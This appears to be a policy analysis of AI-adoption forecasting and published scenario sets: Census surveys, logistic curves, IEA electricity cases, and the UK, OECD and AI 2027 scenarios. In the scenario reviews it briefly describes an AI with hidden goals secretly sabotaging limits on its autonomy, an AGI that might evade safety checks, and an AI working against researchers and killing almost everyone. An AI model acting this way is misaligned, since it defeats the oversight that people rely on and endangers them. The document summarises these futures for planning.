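| Survey of Business Uncertainty (Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta) | Executives | Workers whose firm uses AI, whether or not they do | 78% |

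In the United States, 95 per cent of firms have fewer than 50 employees, but these firms employ only 27 per cent of workers. If a town had nine cafés with ten staff each and a bank with 910 staff, and only the bank used AI, 10 per cent of the town's firms would use AI, but 91 per cent of their workers would be at a firm that did.

Allen thinks differences of this kind are the main reason for the gap, but they probably explain less than half of it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, weights the bureau's own survey by employment, which raises the result only from 18 to 32 per cent. Something else must account for the remaining 46 points of the gap. Firms answering the Census Bureau may report only substantial use, because the survey used to ask specifically about producing goods or services. Executives may feel pressure to say their company uses AI.

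The Census figure has risen since then. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a table of the bureau's results from the consultancy Kent Applied, shows that 17.3 per cent of firms used AI in mid-November 2025 and 25.0 per cent at the start of November 2026. Health care and social assistance was close to the average, at 25.3 per cent, but nursing and residential care homes used AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient services.

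Payment records give a higher figure. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026. It uses an index from Ramp, which issues corporate cards and can see what its customers buy. Ramp's customers are not a random sample of American firms, and the index misses free tools and AI features inside other software.

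Occasional use is much more common than heavy use. Of the 41 per cent of workers who used generative AI at work in November 2025, fewer than a third used it daily. Among the executives in the Atlanta survey, 35 per cent used AI for no more than an hour a week. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a survey of 2,473 small-business owners who had completed a Goldman Sachs training programme. Of these, 86 per cent used AI, but only 15 per cent had fully integrated it into their main operations. These owners are evidently not typical, since the Census Bureau finds AI use at fewer than a quarter of small firms.

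Revenue and electricity use are indirect measures of adoption. The Fortune article *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. The world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, much of it for ordinary computing such as email and video.

| Measure | Period | Growth |
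|---|---|---|
| Electricity used by all data centres | 2025 | 17% |
| US workers who use generative AI in their job | Year to November 2025 | 31% |
| US firms that use AI | November 2025 to November 2026 | 45% |
| Electricity used by AI-focused data centres | 2025 | 50% |
| Active users of the main AI providers | About a year | 200% |
| Revenue of the main AI providers | About a year | 400% |

The figures for electricity, users and revenue are global and come from the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026). The periods don't match exactly, but that doesn't explain such large differences in growth rates. Revenue grew faster than the number of users, so revenue per user was about two-thirds higher than a year earlier.

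### A curve with an unknown ceiling

New products often spread along an S-shaped, or logistic, curve. Adoption starts slowly because few people have seen the product, speeds up as users show it to others, and slows down when few potential users remain. The formula is:

adoption = K ÷ (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Here K is the ceiling, the share of people or firms that will ever adopt the product, and r sets the speed of adoption. The date is t, m is the date when adoption reaches half the ceiling, and e is about 2.718. The ratio of users to remaining potential users is easier to calculate by hand because it grows by the same factor every year.

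Suppose that 5 per cent of hospitals use an AI system one year and 10 per cent the next. If every hospital will eventually use it, the ratio of current users to those yet to adopt rises from 5:95 to 10:90, a factor of 2.11. If only 40 per cent ever will, the ratio rises from 5:35 to 10:30, a factor of 2.33. A logistic curve with either ceiling passes exactly through both figures, so they cannot be used to determine which ceiling is correct.

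| Years after adoption reaches 10% | Ceiling of 40% | Ceiling of 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.5% | 19.0% |
| 2 | 25.8% | 33.1% |
| 3 | 32.4% | 51.1% |
| 5 | 38.3% | 82.3% |

A year later the two forecasts are only 1.5 points apart. In principle, a third survey is enough to calculate the ceiling, but small errors in the survey change the answer greatly. A third result of 18 per cent implies a ceiling of 50 per cent, 18.5 per cent implies 67, and 19 per cent implies 100. Surveys are rarely that precise. The Census Bureau's figure for all firms fell by 1.4 points in two weeks early in 2026 and had recovered a month later. So many firms are unlikely to have given up AI for just a few weeks.

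After three years the gap is 19 points, which any decent survey would detect, but a health ministry would have had to decide how many radiologists to train by then.

The American data do not yet fit a logistic curve with any ceiling, because the percentage growth rate on such a curve falls from the beginning. In Census results averaged over a few surveys at a time, the share of firms using AI rose by about 14 per cent in the 21 weeks to late April 2026 and by about 21 per cent in the next 21 weeks. Growth is probably departing from the curve because AI keeps improving. More firms find a use for it each year, which raises the ceiling, whereas a logistic curve has a fixed one.

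Changes in the survey question can also give false signals. In September 2025, the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart in which AI use at large companies seemed to be falling, from about 14 to 12 per cent. A curve fitted to it would have put the ceiling at about 14 per cent. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) updates the chart. In November 2025, the Census Bureau began asking whether a business used AI in "any of its business functions", instead of only in producing goods or services. Under the new wording, reported use at large companies was about 30 per cent in early 2026 and 41 per cent that October.

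The bureau changed its question again in October 2026, when an executive order required it to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The results have changed little so far.

### The IEA's electricity cases

Forecasters have developed base and alternative cases most fully for electricity use. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, part of its 2025 report *Energy and AI*, has a Base Case in which data centres use 945 TWh in 2030, up from 415 TWh in 2024. Three other cases diverge from it, mostly after 2030.

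| Case | Main assumptions | Electricity use in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | Faster adoption of AI and fewer delays in building data centres | more than 1,700 TWh |
| Base | Industry projections for servers, adjusted for limits on supply | about 1,200 TWh |
| High Efficiency | The same demand for AI, met with less electricity | about 970 TWh |
| Headwinds | Slower adoption, local bottlenecks and tight supplies | about 700 TWh |

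The highest case is about 2.4 times the lowest after eleven years. In the spread formula, that ratio corresponds to a yearly growth error of about 4 percentage points in either direction, compared with 79 points for time horizons.

All three departures are variants by the standards of the 1980s study, because they change only the speed of adoption, the efficiency of the equipment or the pace of construction. Even in the Headwinds Case, data centres use about 70 per cent more electricity in 2035 than in 2024. None of the cases includes a collapse in investment or laws that keep AI out of whole professions.

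The central projection has risen by only 6 per cent in the year and a half or so since. The IEA's 2026 update raised the figure for 2030 to 950 TWh, and its *World Energy Outlook* in November 2026 raised it to 1,000, as Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports. According to *The IEA Weighs in*, by a former US State Department adviser who reviewed the 2025 report, the update's only significant revision was to lower the Lift-Off Case for the next few years, because nobody can build data centres that fast.

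Data centres take a long time to build, which helps keep the projection steady, much as the slow replacement of power stations steadies energy use. In September 2026, the IEA tracked 93 large AI data centres with a combined capacity of 17 gigawatts, which should reach about 50 gigawatts once construction finishes. Running the extra 33 gigawatts at full power all year would use about 290 TWh, roughly three-quarters of the growth in AI data centres' electricity demand that the IEA expects by 2030. Servers seldom run at full power, so the actual contribution would be smaller, but much of the expected growth is already on order.

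The total also looks steady because two fast trends have nearly cancelled out. According to the IEA, the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, while AI-focused data centres used 50 per cent more electricity in 2025. If both figures covered the same kinds of work, the amount of work must have risen about fifteenfold. Had efficiency improved only fivefold, that work would have needed three times as much electricity as the year before. There were not enough data centres to run it, so users would have faced higher prices or limits on use.

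Different editions can agree on a projection and still be wrong, as the IEA's long run of low forecasts for solar power showed. The agency's projection for 2025 was accurate, but it was made only a year ahead.

### Whether organisations set the pace

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they think how fast people and organisations change will limit the pace of that transformation more than the technology will. Narayanan and Kapoor developed this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which also counts electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

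One example from Kapoor and colleagues is medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but each new drug still has to go through clinical trials, which take years. They want researchers to ask how regulators could make trials faster, for instance by accepting more tests done on computers. They criticise both people who assume that superintelligence will remove such obstacles and people who defend existing institutions exactly as they are.

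Software is a good test of the argument because programmers took up AI early and face little regulation. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads did not rise to match. Releases would rise by roughly that much if writing code had been about a third of the work behind a release and the rest took as long as before.

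*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share the company later reversed did not rise. This is good evidence that managers can speed up AI adoption. However, a proposed change is an intermediate product, like the coding activity in the other study, and the company's customers may not have noticed any difference.

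There are other reasons to expect faster adoption than with earlier technologies. Electricity needed new wiring and machines, but AI reaches most offices through computers they already own. New firms can organise around AI from the start, and Allen cites research showing that the number of new AI-related businesses jumped in 2023. The Government Office for Science expects competition between companies and between countries to drive rapid adoption in most futures, although all of its scenarios include barriers to adoption.

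The disagreement depends largely on which steps cause the delay. AI may soon review code in addition to writing it, and releases would then catch up with coding. A trial that must follow patients for five years will still take five years, however good the software is, unless regulators accept a different kind of evidence. Hospitals will therefore probably adopt AI for letters and appointments well before they let it make diagnoses alone.

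### From adoption to economic growth

Estimates of AI's effect on the economy vary even more than estimates of adoption. One of the lowest is in Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), which multiplies three numbers. AI could affect about 20 per cent of tasks, weighted by pay. Firms would find it profitable to use AI for about 23 per cent of those tasks within ten years. Where firms used AI, it would cut the total cost of a task by about 14 per cent.

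0.20 × 0.23 × 0.14 ≈ 0.0064

With unrounded inputs, the result is a productivity gain of about 0.66 per cent over a decade, and an output gain of roughly 1 per cent once investment responds. The second input is a forecast of adoption. If firms used AI for every task it could affect, the productivity gain would be nearly 3 per cent. Slow adoption is therefore the main reason the estimate is low, but the gain would not be large even with complete adoption.

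Goldman Sachs, in *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (2023), estimated that AI could raise world output by 7 per cent over ten years. This is several times Acemoglu's figure, but adds only about 0.7 points to annual growth. A boost of that size would raise American growth from 2.2 to about 3 per cent, well short of the 5.4 per cent that the public's survey answers imply for 2030.

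In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh asked what would happen if machines could eventually do every task that people can. Labour then no longer limits production, and output can grow as fast as the economy can build more machines. Wages may rise for a while but collapse if automation becomes complete. If some tasks always remain too complex for machines, wages can keep rising.

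In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) used five such studies to draw five paths for world income per person up to 2050, which range from explosive growth to human extinction. They attribute most of the disagreement to assumptions about AI capability. The low estimates are based only on models like GPT-4 and allow for slow adoption, while the high ones assume AGI.

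A range from Acemoglu's figure to Korinek and Suh's therefore mixes differences in capability with differences in adoption. A planner can learn more by holding capability fixed and varying adoption. In Acemoglu's calculation, doubling the share of tasks for which firms use AI doubles the gain, to about 1.3 per cent. In Korinek and Suh's scenario of full automation, even moderate adoption might change the economy more than that.

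### A reference and four surprises

The Census measure can supply a reference scenario for American firms. The variants below are logistic curves through the results for mid-November 2025 and early November 2026, with ceilings of 40, 60 and 100 per cent. The right ceiling is unknown. The 60 per cent curve serves as the reference because it gives almost the same result as continuing to add eight percentage points a year.

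Revenue grows by half each year in the low variant, doubles in the reference scenario and triples in the high variant. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue almost tripled in the year to the third quarter of 2026. The figures for the surprise scenarios are only illustrative.

| Scenario | US firms using AI at the end of 2029 | AI developers' revenue at the end of 2029 (end of 2026 = 1) |
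|---|---|---|
| Low variant | 38% | 3.4 |
| Reference | 49% | 8 |
| High variant | 61% | 27 |
| Bans spread | 15% | 2 |
| Spending stops growing | 45% | 1 |
| The best models stay inside | 45% | 5 |
| Firms reorganise around AI | 85% | 50 |

The *bans spread* scenario starts in September 2026, when the two largest school districts in the United States announced bans on students' use of generative AI. Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026) reports that New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools and that Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. In the scenario, AI systems then give thousands of patients the wrong dose of a drug in 2027, insurers stop covering mistakes made with AI, and professional bodies forbid their members to use it. Adoption falls, which it can never do on a logistic curve.

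Under a ban, actual use of AI would fall less than surveys suggested. Early surveys of generative AI at work found a lot of use that managers did not know about or had not approved, and a ban would encourage more of it. If a hospital's doctors consulted AI on their own phones, the hospital would face the risks of adoption without any record of that use.

The scenario in which *spending stops growing* comes from OpenAI's accounts. In September 2026 many outlets reported annualised revenue of $70 billion, a figure that counted sales through partners in full. Axios's *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) corrected it. A forecast that started from $70 billion would have been 40 per cent too high, an error equal to about six months of growth in the reference scenario. Fortune reports that revenue then stayed roughly flat for the two months to the end of November,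 though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

Two flat months at a single company are weak evidence of a general stall. Ramp's data suggest that some customers may have gone elsewhere, since more businesses now pay Anthropic than OpenAI. In the surprise scenario, though, customers everywhere decide that cheap or free models are good enough, and more firms use AI each year without paying more for it. Data-centre investment has become too large for technology companies to fund themselves, according to the IEA, and depends on what investors expect to earn. A long stall in revenue would therefore slow data-centre construction and, later, the growth of AI capability.

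In the scenario *the best models stay inside*, developers use their strongest systems for their own work and sell weaker ones. Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reports that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be released safely, and staff are debating whether to keep future models internal. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

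The capability and adoption figures in this scenario both fall within the ranges set by the variants, as they did in the earlier example of high capability and low adoption. The surprise is the growing gap between the models developers have internally and those everyone else can buy. A police force that judged the threat by public models would be unprepared if criminals stole an internal one. The scenario would end quickly if a competitor released a model of similar strength, so it depends on either an agreement among developers to withhold their strongest models or a lead that others cannot close.

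*Firms reorganise around AI* is the only surprise scenario in which adoption exceeds the high variant. It begins with more companies issuing orders like the one He and colleagues studied. Companies that double their output take customers from those that don't, and the survivors rebuild their procedures so that AI also does the checking and approval. For adoption to reach 85 per cent of firms by 2029, very small businesses would have to use AI too, probably through features in the accounting and booking software they already have.

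### Is adoption steadier than capability?

Forecasts of the number of firms using AI span a much narrower range than forecasts of AI time horizons. For the end of 2029, the high variant for adoption is 1.6 times the low one, while METR's newest fit for time horizons gives a 24-fold range.

Firms have also been good at forecasting their own AI use. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that in surveys from December 2025 to May 2026, 20 to 23 per cent of firms expected to be using AI within six months. From June to early November, 21 to 25 per cent were using it. Firms' forecasts for the first half of 2025 were also about right. By contrast, AI experts were asked in spring 2026 to forecast time horizons at the end of the year, and most of the growth they expected had happened by May.

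Part of the steadiness comes from how the survey measures adoption. A share that stands at 25 per cent can at most quadruple. The survey also counts a firm only once, whether one employee has asked a chatbot a single question or AI agents run the accounts department. Measures that reflect heavier use vary more. The high variant for revenue is eight times the low one, and the gap would be wider if prices were as hard to predict as use.

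Adoption may also become less steady if capability starts to grow much faster. Firms' forecasts have worked while AI was mostly a tool for their existing staff, but they might not work for systems that could replace a department. For the next three years, a health ministry could reasonably base its reference case on the share of hospitals that have an AI system for reading X-rays, which is unlikely to change quickly. It should base its surprise scenarios on what hospitals allow the system to do without a radiologist, because a single change in law or insurance could alter that within months.

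## How published AI scenario sets use the method

A health ministry can take some of its AI scenarios from published sets. Governments and institutes have produced several that look ahead to about 2030, and some ministries already test plans against them. The publishers seldom label one scenario as the reference or say whom the others should surprise, so a planner has to work out which scenario is the reference and how far the others depart from it.

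### Five scenarios from 32 combinations

The British government's AI scenarios have been through two editions. Officials wrote the first in 2023 for the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. It is dated January 2024, but the government did not publish it until April 2025.

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) drew on more than 70 experts. It grouped 27 uncertainties into five broad ones: what AI can do, who controls it and has access to it, how safe it is, how much people use it, and how well countries cooperate. It then defined two extreme outcomes for each in 2030. For capability, for example, the higher outcome was an early form of AGI that acts without human input and improves itself, and the lower was gradual improvement in systems that answer prompts under human oversight.

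Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 32 combinations. The team compared every outcome with every other and threw out the combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts then voted to help choose the five most diverse and interesting, and the team wrote a story for each.

A few judgements about which pairs of values are compatible can account for most of this narrowing. If a team decides that high capability cannot go with open access, it eliminates eight of the 32 combinations, because the other three uncertainties have two values each and so combine in 2 × 2 × 2 ways. The experts thought high capability fitted best with controlled access, but the team kept one scenario with high capability and open access, so it did not treat their view as a strict rule.

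The team also deliberately left new British government policies out of the scenarios, so that departments could use them to test such policies. It left out largely favourable futures as well, because most of the experts thought a good outcome would need government action, and so the first edition could not include a pleasant surprise.

### The 2026 edition

For the second edition, in June 2026, the Government Office for Science kept the method, split one of the five uncertainties to make six, and grouped the new scenarios by speed of AI progress. Progress slows in Slow Burn and Open Frontier, continues in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, and takes off in Take-Off. The team defines all three speeds relative to current trends, so the middle pair serves as a reference, although the team does not call any of the scenarios one.

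An annex matches each new scenario with an old one. The scores run from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

| 2023 scenario | Capability | Use | 2026 scenario | Capability | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 2 | Slow Burn | 1 | 1 |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | 3 | Open Frontier | 1 | 3 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 2 | Augmented Growth (new themes) | 3 | 4 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 3 | Transformation Economy | 3 | 5 |
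| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 5 | Take-Off | 5 | 4 |

Three of the five capability scores fell and none rose, but the team had also redrawn the scale, so a lower score does not necessarily mean less capable AI. In AI Disappoints, which scores 1, AI in 2030 still struggles with complex reasoning and high-quality video, and usually needs close supervision. In the two 2026 scenarios that also score 1, AI writes nearly all code, outperforms experts in cybersecurity and completes tasks in such fields that would take a skilled person days. In under three years, the least capable AI the team thought plausible for 2030 had become much more capable, but its score had not changed. A reader comparing the two editions therefore faces much the same problem as a bank comparing vintages of the NGFS climate scenarios. Even within the second edition, Slow Burn's score for access to AI is 2 in the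 annex and 3 in the scenario itself.

Some changes corrected the logic of the first edition. The team raised adoption in Transformation Economy from 3 to 5 because AI could hardly displace many workers unless many firms used it. Other changes reflected new expectations. In Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, an AGI-like system passes the agreed safety checks, but experts worry that it might evade them. In Take-Off, the leading system has hidden goals, controls critical systems and secretly sabotages attempts to limit its autonomy. The safety score fell from 4 to 1 between the two scenarios.

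The revision also removed a useful combination of high capability and low use. In Unpredictable Advanced AI, which scored 5 for capability and only 2 for use, open-source developers release powerful agents in the late 2020s, and skilled people and start-ups take them up quickly while most other organisations hold back. The team merged this scenario into Take-Off, which has an adoption score of 4, because the two overlapped.

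No scenario in the second edition combines high capability with low adoption. The team says that this combination is possible, for instance if legal or cultural barriers persist, but that its scenarios generally assume more capable AI will lead to more adoption. A department that reads only the scenarios could therefore repeat the mistake in the earlier example, where the outcome fell inside both ranges but far from every scenario.

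It is also debatable whether the middle pair continues the trend. In those scenarios, the AI of 2030 completes tasks that could take an experienced person a month or longer. The team does not give a success rate, and the answer depends on it:

- At 50 per cent success, the horizon was 12 hours in February 2026. If it doubles every seven months, it reaches a working month (about 170 hours) in spring 2028. If it doubles every 129 days, as in METR's newest fit, it gets there in mid-2027.
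- At 80 per cent success, the horizon was about three hours in May 2026. Doubling every seven months would take it to roughly 220 hours, or five and a half working weeks, by the end of 2029.

A month-long task in 2030 is therefore a reasonable continuation of METR's original trend at the stricter success rate, but a marked slowdown by the other measures. The team says it did not extrapolate from any single benchmark, and it may be right to expect less on messy real-world work. But a planner who takes "continued" to mean the recent pace of growth in time horizons will underestimate that pace.

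The Department of Health and Social Care has adapted the scenarios. It assumed high AI capability and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, because it thought the important question was how the health system would use advanced AI. Officials then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and others to check whether the scenarios were believable and complete.

Narrowing the set to three scenarios made the exercise easier to apply to hospitals, but it dropped both scenarios in which progress slows. The three that remain all have adoption scores of 4 or 5. The department treated the depth of adoption as uncertain, which may have restored some variety. Still, a plan that relies on much better AI by 2030 most needs to be tested against a scenario in which that AI does not arrive by then.

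### Whether the first edition contained the AI of 2026

The 2023 scenarios describe 2030, so it is too early to judge them fully. But each also lists turning points for 2025, which are easier to check.

One clear success was in AI "Wild West", where in 2025 authoritarian states start to market AI services around the world that are cheap and capable enough for some people in Britain to use. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, a year after the date on the text.

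Other scenarios matched events less closely. In AI Disrupts the Workforce, a worldwide shortage of data centres pushes developers towards narrow systems. In fact, the largest technology firms more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025, and developers built more general agents. In Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, a major new architecture drives rapid progress. Progress was rapid, but the Government Office for Science attributes the largest recent gains to later stages of training, including teaching models to reason before they answer.

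By 2026, AI was already more capable than the AI in the scenario "AI Disappoints", which is set in 2030. It was probably less capable than the system in "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", which can work on one task for days or weeks and complete almost any task without specific training.

None of the scenarios matched the pattern of access to AI in 2026. A few companies had the best models, and developers released open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) of equal ability about three months later. Open-source systems are far behind the best in Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, but overtake the big laboratories in Unpredictable Advanced AI. AI "Wild West" has roughly the right mix of suppliers, but its AI is only moderately capable.

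The 2023 set contained most of the elements of 2026, but no single scenario combined them. Capability in 2026 fell within the set's range, which is not much of an achievement because that range ran from gradual improvement to early AGI.

Some of the first edition's most accurate ideas were outside its scenarios, in a list of ten "wildcards" that the team thought possible but unlikely by 2030. They included a self-improving superintelligence, a movement to protect AI systems, and people becoming less sociable because AI meets their social needs. Versions of all three appear in the main scenarios of 2026. In Take-Off, automated research sets off rapid self-improvement and some people argue for AI rights. In Slow Burn, the mildest scenario, many young people depend on AI companions for friendship and romance.

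The IIASA study's list of possible surprises fared similarly, and the finished scenarios also omitted its best entry. The 2026 edition again leaves users to add the shocks. It suggests three types, with an example of each: policies that fail, trends that stop and events nobody expects. In one example, the big technology companies lose their lead and cannot catch up. Given what happened to the first list, departments would benefit from extending this one.

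### The OECD's four speeds

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published its own set of scenarios in February 2026. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues describe four futures that differ mainly in how fast AI advances.

| Scenario | What AI can do in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Tasks that take people hours, with substantial human support |
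| Progress slows | Well-defined tasks that take people hours or days |
| Progress continues | Many professional digital tasks that might take people a month |
| Progress accelerates | Most or all cognitive tasks, as well as people or better |

"Progress continues" is the reference scenario. The paper also scores nine kinds of ability in each scenario, from language to robotics, on a scale of 1 to 5, but it gives no probabilities. Hobbs and colleagues concluded that the evidence could not rule out any of the four scenarios, and the experts they consulted had little confidence in their ability to predict the pace. This is a reasonable position, but a scenario that can't be ruled out may still be unlikely. Without probabilities, the paper doesn't help a ministry that can fund only one contingency plan choose between planning for a stall and planning for an acceleration.

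The lowest scenario also went out of date quickly. It assumes that capability stays at roughly the level of October 2025, when the researchers stopped collecting evidence. The longest time horizon METR had measured by then was 2 hours 17 minutes, for GPT-5. By the month of publication, the longest was 12 hours, about five times as long, though METR had enlarged its set of tasks in between. For software at least, a stall beginning at publication would have started from a higher level than the scenario assumes.

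Each of the four main scenarios has two variations. Some of these, "Socially-Limited AI", "Forgetful AI" and "Digital Only AI", depart from the trend in more interesting ways than the main scenarios do, because they change the mix of abilities. For a hospital, whether an AI is good at dealing with patients as well as everything else may matter more than whether it arrives two years sooner or later. AGI and superintelligence are both variations on the accelerating scenario.

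The OECD and British scenario sets agree closely, but they are not independent. In the fastest scenario of each, robots can handle "complex tasks in dynamic real-world environments in many industries and roles", in exactly the same words. Hamish Hobbs, the OECD paper's lead author, helped to review the British update, and a researcher from Britain's AI Security Institute, which worked on that update, contributed to the OECD paper. Governments ought to consult each other's experts, but the two sets should count for less than two separate opinions, for the same reason that Beath and colleagues would give less weight to near-identical climate scenarios.

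### Endings and probabilities

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, covers a similar span. The five scenarios in CFG's *The future of AI* range from a new "AI winter", in which progress and investment dry up, to an intelligence explosion, and they have ten endings between them. Different endings add variety with little extra work, and they show readers that the same technology can lead to different results depending on later decisions.

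CFG borrowed from older scenario work. Shell's energy scenarios, for example, showed how shortages and geopolitics can speed up or hold back the spread of a technology, and a RAND study linked groups of technical breakthroughs to particular military crises. CFG chose its scenarios for both plausibility and diversity. If the experiment by Derbyshire and colleagues is a guide, considering plausibility probably kept the set closer to conventional expectations than choosing for diversity alone would have.

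The appliedAI Institute in Munich attaches probabilities to its three projections, which makes them easier to judge afterwards. For example, a set of scenarios might give a slow future a 20 per cent chance, a medium one 50 per cent and a fast one 30 per cent. The Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, counts the future that occurred as 1 and the others as 0, then adds up the squared differences between these values and the probabilities.

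- If the medium future occurs, the score is 0.2² + 0.5² + 0.3² = 0.38.
- If the fast one occurs, it is 0.2² + 0.5² + 0.7² = 0.78.
- Someone who knew nothing and gave each future a third would score 0.67 either way.

If the fast future occurred, everyone could see that such a set had done worse than a forecast made in ignorance. One result would prove little, but a record over several editions would be informative.

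Forecasters could not assign probabilities to the British scenarios in their present form. The Government Office for Science says that the scenarios are not mutually exclusive and that the real future will include elements of each. To assign probabilities, forecasters would need to define boundaries between the scenarios, such as the level of capability that separates "slowed" from "continued".

### AI 2027

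In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors instead describe a single path in detail, almost month by month. They aimed for predictive accuracy.

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company. Its AI becomes a superhuman programmer in March 2027 and speeds up research so much that superintelligence arrives around the end of the year. In the autumn, researchers find evidence that the company's best model is working against them, and a committee has to decide whether to slow down. In one ending, the company doesn't slow down, and AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, the company slows down, builds models that people can monitor more easily, and keeps control.

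The authors wrote forwards, one period at a time, without aiming at a particular ending, whereas participants in the 1986 workshop outside Stockholm worked backwards. The authors added the second ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. The two versions are identical up to the autumn of 2027, so comparing them does not show how much the pace of progress might vary before then.

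AI 2027 argues that working out a complete path makes its writers notice questions and connections they would otherwise miss, and that concrete predictions let people check years later who was right. Both points are sound. It also notes that a similar story Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 correctly anticipated American controls on chip exports and AI models that reason step by step. That is impressive for its date, though it is one success by one author.

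The main objection is that a chain of plausible steps can be improbable as a whole. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening given all the earlier ones, the chance of all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. With twenty steps it is about 1 per cent. Readers who find each step believable can easily overlook this, especially since extra detail tends to make a story more convincing.

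The objection is much stronger against the whole story than against its central claim, which does not depend on every step. In *AI 2027*, for example, Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's best model. The theft is important to the plot, but AI could transform research without it. If take-off by the end of 2027 requires only four of the ten steps, its chance is 0.8⁴, or 41 per cent. An independent route to take-off with a 20 per cent chance would raise the total to about 53 per cent.

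Any other equally detailed account of 2027 would also be improbable, including one in which nothing much happens. A planner needs to compare the chance of take-off with the chance of slower progress, and cannot do that from a single scenario.

"AI 2027" places AGI earlier than the middle of its authors' range. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2028 when the story appeared, and some of his co-authors expected it later.

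AI 2027's predictions for specific dates have a mixed record. AI 2027 predicted that AI agents would score 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, in mid-2025. The best models scored about 75 per cent that August and 81 per cent in November. When the AI Futures Project reviewed its predictions for 2025, it estimated that progress had been roughly 65 per cent as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, the superhuman programmer would arrive 35 months after publication instead of 23, in about March 2028 rather than March 2027.

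The claims about research have held up better. In the story, AI makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50 per cent faster in early 2026 and about twice as fast by the end of the year. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace had doubled by October 2026, which implies a larger speed-up in algorithmic progress than in the story, unless the true figure is near the bottom of METR's range.

Some of the political claims are hard to judge as right or wrong. In the story, China starts to nationalise its AI research in mid-2026. In June 2026, the Government Office for Science still listed DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot as separate developers, but described them as "effectively public-private partnerships".

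By November 2025 Kokotajlo expected AGI around 2030, two years later than he had expected when the scenario was published, but in 2026 he and Lifland moved their dates earlier. A ministry that copied each revision would have relaxed its plans and then had to tighten them within about a year. Tying plans to observable events, like the triggers that Sarma and colleagues propose, would avoid some of these reversals.

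### Speed and kind

The British and OECD sets and *AI 2027* give different answers to the questions a planner would ask of any scenario set.

| Set | Reference | Surprise | Numbers and probabilities | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 2023 | None named | Mostly in the wildcards, outside the scenarios | Scores, no probabilities | Replaced in June 2026 |
| UK, 2026 | None named, but "continued" progress serves as one | Take-Off, for most officials | Scores, no probabilities | Second edition |
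| OECD, 2026 | "Progress continues" | Mostly in the variations | Scores and task lengths, no probabilities | First edition |
| *AI 2027* | The path itself | Take-off, for most readers but not for the authors | Dated figures, with probabilities published separately | One edition, but the authors' timelines have changed several times |

Most of these scenarios vary the speed of progress. This is understandable, since people disagree mainly about dates, and capability is easier to describe on a scale than changes in law or public opinion. But faster and slower versions of the same trend are only variants, and a set that changes nothing else adds little to a table of doubling times.

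Transformation Economy is the best exception. Its AI has the same capability score as in Augmented Growth, and British firms adopt it even more widely, yet economic growth falls. Companies replace so many workers that consumers spend less, and much of the profit goes to AI developers overseas. In Augmented Growth, where AI mostly assists workers, the economy booms. A finance ministry that expected better AI to bring higher tax revenue would learn more from comparing these two scenarios than from Take-Off, in which growth is rapid despite mass unemployment.

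The published scenarios include almost no deliberate limits on AI. In one ending of *AI 2027*, one company slows down. In the British scenarios of 2026, shortages of computing power and data or conflict abroad slow progress, but developers never agree to stop training and no profession forbids its members to use AI. This is partly because the British set excludes new British policies. The exclusion makes sense for testing those policies, but it removes one of the most likely causes of a sudden break in adoption. A health department using the set would have to add such a policy itself, for example a 2028 law that forbids hospitals to act on an AI diagnosis no doctor has checked.
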